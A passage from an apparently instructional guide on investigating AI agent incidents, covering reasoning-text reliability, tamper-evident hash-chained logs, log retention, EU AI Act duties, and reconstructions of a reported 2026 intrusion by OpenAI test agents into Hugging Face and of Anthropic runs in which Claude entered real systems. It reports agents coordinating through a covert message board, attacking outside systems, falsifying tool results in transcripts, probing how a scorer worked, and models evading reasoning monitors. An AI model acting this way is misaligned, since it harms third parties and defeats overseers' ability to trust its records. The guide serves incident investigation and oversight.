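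The two percentages also show how much an investigator can infer from silence. Suppose that the other evidence makes it a coin toss whether a model took a shortcut, and its reasoning doesn't mention one. Assume that a model which took no shortcut would never mention taking one. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, the probability that it took one falls to

0.112 / (0.112 + 1) ≈ 10%

If 36.4% go unmentioned, it falls only to about 27%. These figures come from one small run and shouldn't be applied to the retailer's agent. For most commercial agents, nobody outside the developer knows the rate, so reasoning text that doesn't mention a plan to delete the database is weak evidence that the agent had no such plan.

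Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the later model's safety report, concludes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default and that Argon can often evade a monitor when it has a motive, though it then does worse on hard tasks. This is another reason to establish the exact version, since findings about one model's reasoning may not apply to its successor.

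The retailer may not have the reasoning text. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, explains that the service returns only the final output unless the developer switches on "thought summaries". A summary may omit the sentence that matters. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google withdrew the full reasoning developers had been using to find errors, which some called a "massive regression". The full text may still exist on the provider's servers, so the retailer should ask for it and label whatever it receives as original or summary.

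Once the investigator has the reasoning text, it's best to check each claim separately. If the agent wrote "the orders database is an unused copy", an earlier tool result may contain something that could have suggested this, such as a misleading name or a table that came back empty because of an error. The next tool call should name the same database. If the records show both, the reasoning text has some support as an explanation. If no earlier input could have suggested that the database was unused, the agent may have made the claim up, and the investigator still needs an explanation for the deletion.

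### Keep the records from changing

Investigators have found agents altering their own records, including some that falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face intrusion. People can alter records too, and in the retailer's case both the vendor and the two engineers have something to gain from doing so. Pustozerova and colleagues write that an attacker who knows what an incident report will contain can design an attack that doesn't show up in it.

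The simplest protection is to send each log entry directly to separate storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. That storage should have its own administrator and password. In the PocketOS case, one call reportedly deleted both the live database and its backups. Logs kept under the same cloud account might have been deleted too.

Separate storage protects a log entry only after it arrives. If the agent can change the software that writes the log, it can affect what gets sent. So a record made by a system the agent can't control, such as the database server or the cloud company's network, remains useful even when the agent's own log seems secure.

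An inaccurate clock can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the scaffolding logged the delete command at 14:01:40 and the server logged the deletion at 14:02:00. If the server's clock was running 30 seconds fast, the deletion actually happened at 14:01:30, ten seconds before the agent sent anything. Companies can prevent most of these errors by regularly setting all their machines' clocks from the same source. After an incident, the investigator should compare each machine's clock with a reliable one and write down the difference before anybody corrects it.

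To make later edits detectable, a logging system can use a hash chain. The system computes each entry's hash, or fingerprint, by applying a function H to the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version with three-digit fingerprints shows how the chain works. We give each entry a number made up of its time and a code for the action (1 for listing tables, 2 for deleting a database, 3 for reporting to the user). To get the entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so we start from 0.

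| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58, list tables | 13581 | 0 + 13581 = 13581 | 581 |
| 14:02, delete database | 14022 | 7 × 581 + 14022 = 18089 | 089 |
| 14:03, report to user | 14033 | 7 × 89 + 14033 = 14656 | 656 |

At 14:03 the system sends the last fingerprint, 656, to the retailer's lawyer. A week later, somebody changes "delete database" to "list tables" in the second entry. That entry's number becomes 14021, its fingerprint becomes 088, and the third fingerprint becomes 649. The lawyer's copy no longer matches, which shows that the log has changed since 14:03.

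The lawyer's copy is essential because somebody who can edit the whole log can also recalculate every fingerprint after the edit, which makes the false log consistent. They can also cut entries off the end, because what remains is still a valid chain. The system should send a new fingerprint every few minutes to somebody who can't edit the log. Entries added since the last fingerprint was sent are unprotected.

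The toy function has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find a false log that also produces 656. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that share one.

Even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a fault caused the system to record the deletion as "list tables", the chain would preserve the mistake. A command that bypassed the log would leave no entry to protect. The chain also doesn't identify who made a change, although saved copies of the earlier fingerprints can help locate the first altered entry.

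The investigator's copies need similar care. For each file, somebody should calculate a fingerprint at the moment of copying and note who made the copy, when, and from which machine. Everyone who later receives the file should add their name and the date. The analysis should use a second copy, leaving the first untouched. Because the two engineers are suspects, neither should copy the server's log alone. If nobody else knows how, someone from outside the team can at least watch and keep the notes.

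### How long the records last

Much of the evidence will be on someone else's servers and will be deleted after a set period. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the retailer and the vendor spent five weeks exchanging letters about safety tests, a transcript kept for 30 days would be deleted before anyone asked for it.

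The retailer should therefore ask the vendor and the cloud company in writing, on the first day, to suspend automatic deletion. The request needs enough detail for them to find the right records, such as the session number, the account, and the start and end times with the time zone. OpenAI users can include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem, which lets the company find the matching logs. If the vendor rents its model from another company, it may have to pass the request on, because that company may delete its records sooner than the vendor does.

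Some contracts don't allow the provider to keep anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. A provider can still check requests for abuse as they arrive without saving them. It's still worth asking for records quickly, because a provider may keep some briefly. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that Google's no-logging option kept logs for 72 hours.

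Zero retention restricts only the provider. The vendor's scaffolding handles all of the model's inputs and outputs, so the vendor could save its own copy. If the vendor chose a zero-retention contract and saved nothing itself, it would have no transcript to defend its agent with. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for zero retention could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

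They want developers to keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation starts. They also suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. By that reasoning, developers should keep logs longer for an agent that can delete a live database than for one that drafts product descriptions.

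The main argument against keeping everything is privacy. The retailer's logs may contain its customers' names and addresses, and European data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold to what they need. Chan and colleagues also worry that if agents take over much of what people now do themselves, an agent's log will be close to a record of its user's life, which governments and companies could abuse.

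They propose limiting how detailed the disclosed records are and how many each party can see. That suits this dispute because the investigator mostly needs commands, database names, times and error messages. The retailer can seal the full log and give the vendor a version with the customers' details removed. If it also gives the vendor the full log's fingerprint, a court could later confirm that nobody has changed the original since. The fingerprint won't prove that the shortened version is fair, so someone both sides trust would have to compare it with the full log.

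Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could cause an incident so that the resulting report exposes a company's secrets. This is another reason to decide separately what to record and what to disclose.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, broadly the companies that develop the systems, to keep the automatically generated logs they control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

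These three duties don't apply yet. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is mainly about reporting serious incidents, but it also protects evidence. A provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, an agent's developer would have to inform them before retraining the model as part of its investigation. But Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply.

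A company could comply with all of this and still lack the record that an investigator needs. The logging articles don't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegated tasks. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Pustozerova and colleagues consider an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory so gradually that nobody recognises the attack until the earliest logs have gone. Even without such an attacker, a company can discover an incident too late. The Israeli news site ynet, citing Reuters, reported that an early version of Claude broke into outside systems during tests in January 2026 and that Anthropic discovered this only in August, despite an earlier review.

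The retailer's agent, which tidies up an order system, would probably not count as high-risk in any case. The records available to the retailer will depend mostly on its contract with the vendor and on what it saved itself. Its next contract could specify which logs the vendor must keep, for how long, and how soon after an incident it must hand them over.

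## Reconstruct the sequence of actions

Once the retailer has its copies, the investigator can work out who did what and in what order. With one agent, one database and 22 minutes to cover, that might take an afternoon. The same procedure works for much larger incidents:

1. Fix the period to investigate.
2. Put all the records on one clock.
3. Attribute each action to a particular run of an agent.
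4. Separate what the agent attempted from what it achieved.
5. Compare the result with records that somebody else made.
6. List what is missing.
7. Revise the account when new records arrive.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows every step at a large scale. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes a task by using the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

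Three organisations reconstructed these events from different records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company didn't yet know which model was behind them. OpenAI had come forward by 27 July, when Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI released its own technical report, and METR published an investigation, carried out with Redwood Research, that drew on the agents' messages and transcripts.

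### Fix the period to investigate

An investigation that starts with the first visible damage usually starts too late. By OpenAI's timeline, data first leaked from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July (all times are in UTC). Hugging Face's reconstruction starts two days earlier, at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still working from a third party's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. It ends at 14:14 on 13 July.

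OpenAI's reconstruction goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the company's internal store of software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes there. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

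The records from before 7 July show that OpenAI had trained the main model while an earlier message board existed. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents later. Somebody who read only the records from 7 July onwards would miss this background and see agents inventing a message board.

An investigation can also miss events that happen after the period it covers. METR's agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it excludes 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, partly with key material that earlier agents had left behind. It also excludes the notes in May. METR points out both omissions.

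It often helps to reconstruct one period in full and search an earlier one only for related actions. The retailer's investigator could reconstruct everything the agent did from 13:40 until somebody disabled its account, then search the previous month for commands that mention the same tables. The finding should give both periods, because "the agent's first attempt" means little unless readers know how far back the investigator searched.

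### Put the records on one clock

For most logs, the investigator only has to convert the times to UTC and correct for the clock errors they noted when copying the logs. METR had a harder problem because the transcripts it received gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions.

The investigators estimated the missing times from places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw the time t₁ at one message and t₂ at another, n messages later, they assigned the kth message in between the time

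t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at its 100th message and 14:10 at its 120th. The 105th message is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. The method assumes that all messages take equally long. If the agent spent eight of those ten minutes waiting for one command to finish, the estimate could be off by several minutes.

METR measured the error in its estimated times by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly tested estimates with other known times close by. METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates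 in between were accurate to within a few minutes.

Because the typical error is 12 seconds, we can't tell which of two agents acted first when their estimated times are five seconds apart. The order is sometimes clear from the content of the records, since an agent can't quote a message before another agent has written it. An impossible order is a sign of a mistake. One of METR's searches placed an apparently falsified record before the agents had set up their message board. METR suspects that the time was wrong, that the transcript was out of order, or that the record wasn't false at all.

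The retailer's case could depend on the order of two commands sent a few seconds apart. If the clean-up script and the agent both sent a deletion at about 14:02, the investigator should use only the database server's times, because that server received both commands and timestamped them with the same clock.

### Attribute each action to a run

Hugging Face's report describes what "the agent" did, in the singular, which was reasonable given the evidence the company had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered the actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox. Hugging Face then matched them to its own logs. Hundreds of agents working through one relay can look like a single intruder to the company they attack.

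OpenAI could tell the agents apart because it had the transcripts, and each transcript belongs to one run. METR then connected the transcripts to the message board by searching for where an agent wrote each message.

The agents chose their own names, which were a poor guide. Two agents working on the same task picked names beginning with "PHASEONE". METR's investigators at first thought the word referred to a phase of some joint project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it usually meant one particular agent, which had assigned work to many of the others.

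Some messages had no matching action in the writer's transcript. In two of the 100 cases that METR checked closely, the system had reset the agent to an earlier state and erased the record of what it did in between. The agent later wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages it didn't remember sending. In another case, a script that an agent had left running sent the message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. An investigator who attributes actions only to whoever was active at the time would misattribute that message. The retailer has the same problem if its agent scheduled a job at 13:50 that deleted the database at 14:02.

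The number of agents that took part depends on how participation is defined. METR's figure of about 700 includes agents that clearly acted in support of the attack, such as by searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face passwords, even if they never got into the company's systems. METR also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack took off, and had been there for at least four hours, joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved were running an unreleased research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

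### Separate attempts from effects

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed and "went nowhere". Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's report, said that every destructive command the agent sent to cloud services was in a mode that only simulates the action. Someone who only counted the destructive commands in the log would have reported a lot of damage that never happened.

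An action can also succeed but have no further effect, so the timeline needs to record how far each action got. The table gives some examples from OpenAI and METR.

| What agents tried to do | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Create new Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI had observed no success |
| Swap a trusted file in OpenAI's package store for their own | The swap worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran the file |
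| Change private Hugging Face source code | An agent opened a draft change and set off an automated process, but nobody merged the draft |
| Run commands on Hugging Face's production machines | Agents ran commands on 41 of them |
| Copy private source code | Agents downloaded four private repositories |

Counting attempted actions as completed ones can substantially inflate a total. METR's copy of the agents' message board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. A separate count, based on what agents had tried to post or had read according to their transcripts, came to about 110,000. METR thinks most of the excess is messages that agents tried and failed to post, with some duplicates.

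Counts also depend on the unit used. The raw copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries because agents had split some 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of pieces each. Hugging Face grouped its 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. Neither total means much on its own, and comparing 17,600 actions with 1.2 million entries would not show that Hugging Face had missed 98% of the attack.

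People outside these organisations could find some evidence because the agents had stored commands and results in public datasets on Hugging Face. Some searched the site's public records and listed further accounts they believed the agents had used, as well as scripts the agents appeared to have placed there. A recovered script is good evidence of what its author intended, but to show that it ran, an investigator needs something it produced, such as a results file that appeared later in the same dataset. Even that file may cover only some of the script's commands.

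These accounts are also relevant to the first row of the table. If agents created them, OpenAI's records are missing that activity, but there is no conflict if agents took over existing accounts. A sensible first check would be when each account was created.

### Compare records from different sources

For four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that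 the two incidents were the same.

OpenAI writes more cautiously that the match made a connection possible. Some of the credentials that agents used in this attack had been exposed on the internet, where two unrelated intruders could both have found them. Hugging Face also recognised the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the outside storage account, and those matches are much harder to explain as coincidence.

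The later accounts agree closely on the main events. OpenAI puts the first leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July and the first command run there at 16:07. METR puts them at about 04:40 and 16:00. METR's account is not fully independent of OpenAI's, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI and took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. Hugging Face's logs are the best outside check on OpenAI's logs.

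The accounts also differ, and a merged timeline would hide that.

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many working credentials did an agent find on 10 July? | – | 14 | Two |
| When did the message board start on 8 July? | – | 16:01 | About 23:00 |
| Who carried out the main break-in? | "The agent" | An instance of the research model | Different agents at different steps |
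| Did agents falsify the transcripts that OpenAI kept? | – | No effect on the logs its graders and monitors see | Yes, in places, in about 7% of those reviewed |
| What did the agents mainly want? | Test solutions | Test solutions | Information about the scorer |

METR's and OpenAI's start times for the message board differ by seven hours, possibly because they counted different events as the start. METR dates the board from the first real message, but adds that the agent that sent it had discovered how to make entries seven hours earlier and had been making test entries since. OpenAI's 16:01 record could well be one of those tests.

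The difference over credentials is harder to explain. Both accounts describe the same discovery, at about 09:40, so perhaps the agent confirmed two of the credentials first and the rest later. The transcript should show whether it did. OpenAI may also be using "an instance" loosely, because other parts of its report describe separate agents building on each other's discoveries.

The disagreement over falsified records is more serious because it affects how far anyone can trust the transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a tool call return a false result. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

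The METR and OpenAI reports may describe different logs or different kinds of tampering. Many agents wanted to change earlier entries, but METR found no case in which one succeeded. METR published its report before seeing OpenAI's, so it doesn't address the conflict. Another investigator could pick a tool call from one of the 96 transcripts and ask OpenAI for every stored copy of it.

An effect record can expose this kind of falsification. One agent tested the trick with a command that should have created a file. The output was false, and when the agent looked for the file, it wasn't there.

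### The disagreement over motive

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI likewise describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, however, concluded that most agents focused more on how the test was scored.

METR argues that the agents had little need to steal a flag, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer never read the transcripts, and METR thinks the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

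Hugging Face's records could hardly have revealed this motive. An agent that downloads a private set of test data does the same thing whether it wants the answers or the scoring rules, and the company's logs contained commands but not the reasoning behind them. METR had the reasoning text and the messages, so its account of the motive is better supported than Hugging Face's, though OpenAI also had the reasoning text and summarised the motive differently. Some agents may simply have wanted the answers. METR found that the agents had various reasons, and it says only that learning about the scorer "seemed" to be the main one.

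Better protection for answer keys might have stopped the agents if they were looking for answers, but probably not if they were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

METR couldn't check its explanation with the main model because OpenAI had shut the model down, so it had to rely on what the agents wrote at the time. METR used other AI systems to read most of that writing.

### Use AI readers and check their work

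Most of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people couldn't read them in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them instead, which took about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

The investigators picked 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with transcripts or trying to warn a human. For each kind, Sol went through every transcript a section at a time, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report. The investigators read the reports and the passages that seemed most important, but they didn't have time to read everything the Sol agents produced, which came to well over a thousand pages.

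The readers made several kinds of mistake:

- One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- The search for falsified tool results missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

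Because of the last two, a reader's count needs a description of its errors. METR knew that the search had missed cases, so "at least 96" is a fair way to report the number of falsified transcripts. The definition given to the reader matters just as much. METR found that at least 20% of agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

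METR also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

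Asking the same model again is a weak check because both readings may share a bias. Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, which was another reason for caution. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught a lie.

The better checks compared the readers' work with something already known. OpenAI used its 20 exact times to test the clock the readers had helped to build. To test how well the readers could trace messages, it repeated the exercise with a larger sample. METR's reader had found the writers of three messages in a batch of 15 about the attack, and OpenAI's more careful search found the writers of six. When METR later traced messages again, it told the reader to try other methods whenever its first search failed. The investigators also read some passages chosen at random, which can reveal things a reader never flagged.

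If there is time, another good check is to have people label a random sample before the reader sees it. If they find 20 falsified results and the reader finds 15 of those, the reader is catching about 75%, so a total of 96 would suggest that the true number is closer to 128. This correction would be rough because 20 cases is a small sample, but it would be better than treating 96 as complete.

Hugging Face had also used AI readers and says they did in hours what would usually take days, though its disclosure doesn't give their error rate. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. Hugging Face advises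 other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

The retailer's transcript is probably short enough for a person to read in full. If it isn't, the investigator could have a different company's model search it for every command that mentions a database, and then read those commands and the steps around them. A simple text search for the word "delete" is a useful comparison because, unlike a model, it can't be swayed by claims or instructions in the transcript.

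### List what is missing

A timeline can look complete when it isn't, so the investigator needs to estimate how much it leaves out. METR did this by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agent and action that produced each one. It found both for 93 messages, the agent but not the exact action for six, and neither for one.

METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 is fairly small for such claims. One failure in 100 puts the upper limit on the share of activity by anyone else at about 4.7%, so the sample barely supports a figure above 95% for the agents' share. The transcripts contained 93 of the 100 sampled items, which is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

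The sample also came entirely from one message board, so it can't show how much the agents did elsewhere. METR estimated or described those gaps separately.

| What may be missing or wrong | How much |
|---|---|
| Messages on the main board by agents with no transcript | One in the sample of 100 |
| Actions missing from the transcripts because of resets or early cut-offs | Somewhat under 10% of activity on the board |
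| Messages in other parts of the package store | At most 5% of messages in the store, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Messages sent entirely outside the store | Probably a small minority, but METR gives no figure |
| False tool results in the transcripts | About 7% of transcripts, in places |
| Messages that agents edited or deleted before anyone copied the board | Unlikely, but METR couldn't rule it out |

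The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false result, not the share of their content that is false. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but a very successful falsification might leave nothing to find. METR doubts that this happened, mainly because it would have expected to see some intermediate cases that were more ambitious than the tests but still detectable.

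The question in the last row of the table arises from a delay. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems to change the board relatively easily. A copy from 13 July would have avoided the question.

The investigator should write down which conclusions each gap could change. If 10% of the activity is missing, the conclusion that hundreds of agents joined the attack still holds, but the claim that no agent tried to warn a human is less certain, because a single missing transcript could contradict it. In the retailer's case, a two-minute gap in the log at 11:00 hardly matters, but the same gap at 14:01 could hide the command that deleted the database.

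### Revise the account

METR's report went through three main versions. On their first visit, at the end of July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. Before they left, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

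On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they traced a sample of messages and found they had transcripts for only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated the share at roughly 30%. They therefore warned in the second draft that they might be missing important events.

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could show how agents attacked Hugging Face but not what proportion did. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators could then determine that about 700 out of 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They also found the false tool results, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

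The other accounts changed as well. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that the intruder had used two ways of running code on its systems. In its summary of the 27 July timeline, the security company Elastic describes one as a way of reading files and only the other as a way of running commands. OpenAI's timeline has the same distinction, with more than 11 hours between the two. The revision therefore changed the reported time at which agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, which matters for working out what they could have done that morning.

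OpenAI first disclosed its role on 21 July. Fortune quotes the company's early explanation that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". By late August, OpenAI had found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), and that those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. That estimate is not directly comparable with the 22%, because a model that found another way to the right flag might count as having solved an impossible task.

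Each version of the reconstruction should have a date, a list of the records it is based on and a note of what changed. Otherwise, readers who find different figures in two versions may accuse the investigators of contradicting themselves. Old versions are worth keeping for the same reason.

Some entries in the final timeline may still have no explanation. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but it didn't examine the ends of their transcripts to confirm this, and its timeline gives the time without a cause.

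## Search stored records for incidents nobody reported

The retailer's investigation began because somebody noticed that a database was missing. The same agent may have deleted other customers' data without anyone noticing, and the vendor's stored logs could show that too. The absence of other complaints is weak evidence that it didn't, because a customer complains only if they notice the loss, suspect the agent and bother to report it. If each of these happens half the time, the vendor hears about one deletion in eight, and three deletions would produce no complaints 67% of the time.

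A lack of automatic alerts can mean just as little. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, so the lack of alerts from them is not evidence of what those conversations contained.

### How to search

A retrospective search has five steps. For the vendor, they might look like this:

1. Define the event: the agent sent a command that deleted data nobody had asked it to delete, and the server carried it out.
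2. Select the runs in which the event was possible, meaning those where the agent had permission to delete something.
3. Screen those runs automatically, with a text search for deletion commands or an AI model that reads each transcript.
4. Read every run that the screen flags, and compare it with the customer's request and the server's log.
5. Read a sample of the runs that the screen didn't flag.

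It's best to define an incident before anyone sees the results, because some cases will be borderline. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests in August 2026, it found that models had exploited several faults in the set-up of their isolated environments but had not compromised any outside system. Those runs count if an incident is defined as "the model took advantage of a containment fault", but not if it is defined as "the model got into somebody else's system".

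### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained access to three organisations' real systems.

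The earliest of these runs dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic had missed it too, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. It says that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that tests built by outside companies were the biggest gap. A sample can easily miss something this rare. A company that reviews a random 5% of its runs has only a 26% chance of including even one of six bad ones.

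In all six runs, Claude's task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions described Claude's surroundings as a simulation, did not limit where it could look, and wrongly said it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In its four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised each time that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, decided that it was still in a simulation, and carried on. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

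In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as a failure in how the tests were set up and run, which had led Claude to treat the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements. It now also blames two faults in the models. The first is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify what the model is doing. The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic took more than six weeks to reach this explanation, although finding the six runs had taken only two days.

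### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the January break-in mentioned earlier. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents.

The July search failed at the second step, selecting the runs. The selection left out the January transcript, so a more accurate screen would not have helped. The best protection against this is to compare the selected runs with a list that somebody else made for another purpose, such as billing records or the test builder's list of sessions.

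Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder cases.

The first search's rate, six in 141,006, is about 1 in 23,500, while the second's, seven in 481 million, is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is much lower mostly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no hacking task and no reason to break into anything.

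Even 141,006 may be too large a denominator, because it counts the runs in which Claude could have obtained access. If the connection was actually open in only 10,000 of them, the rate among those would be about 1 in 1,700. The six runs also weren't independent, because all four Opus 4.7 runs came from one test, whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. If we count incidents instead of runs, the July figure is 1 in 47,000.

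### Correct for false alarms and missed cases

If the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of runs that contain no incident, a search of 141,006 runs will produce about 141 false alarms. If it also flags six real incidents, only about 4% of the flagged runs contain one. A reviewer who dismissed every flagged run without reading it would be right about 96% of the time but would miss all six incidents.

Reviewers can get used to dismissing automated warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

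The screen will also miss some real cases. If it catches 80% of them and has found six, the best estimate of the true number is 6/0.8 = 7.5, so it probably missed one or two.

A single formula corrects for both kinds of error. Let p be the true share of runs that contain the event, q the share that the screen flags, s the share of real cases it catches, and f the share of innocent runs it flags by mistake. The flagged runs are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

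q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Researchers use the same correction for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result. It works well for common behaviours. If a screen flags 3% of runs, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of runs without the behaviour, the true rate is about 2.5%. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.9% or 1.1%, the estimate changes only to 2.7% or 2.4%.

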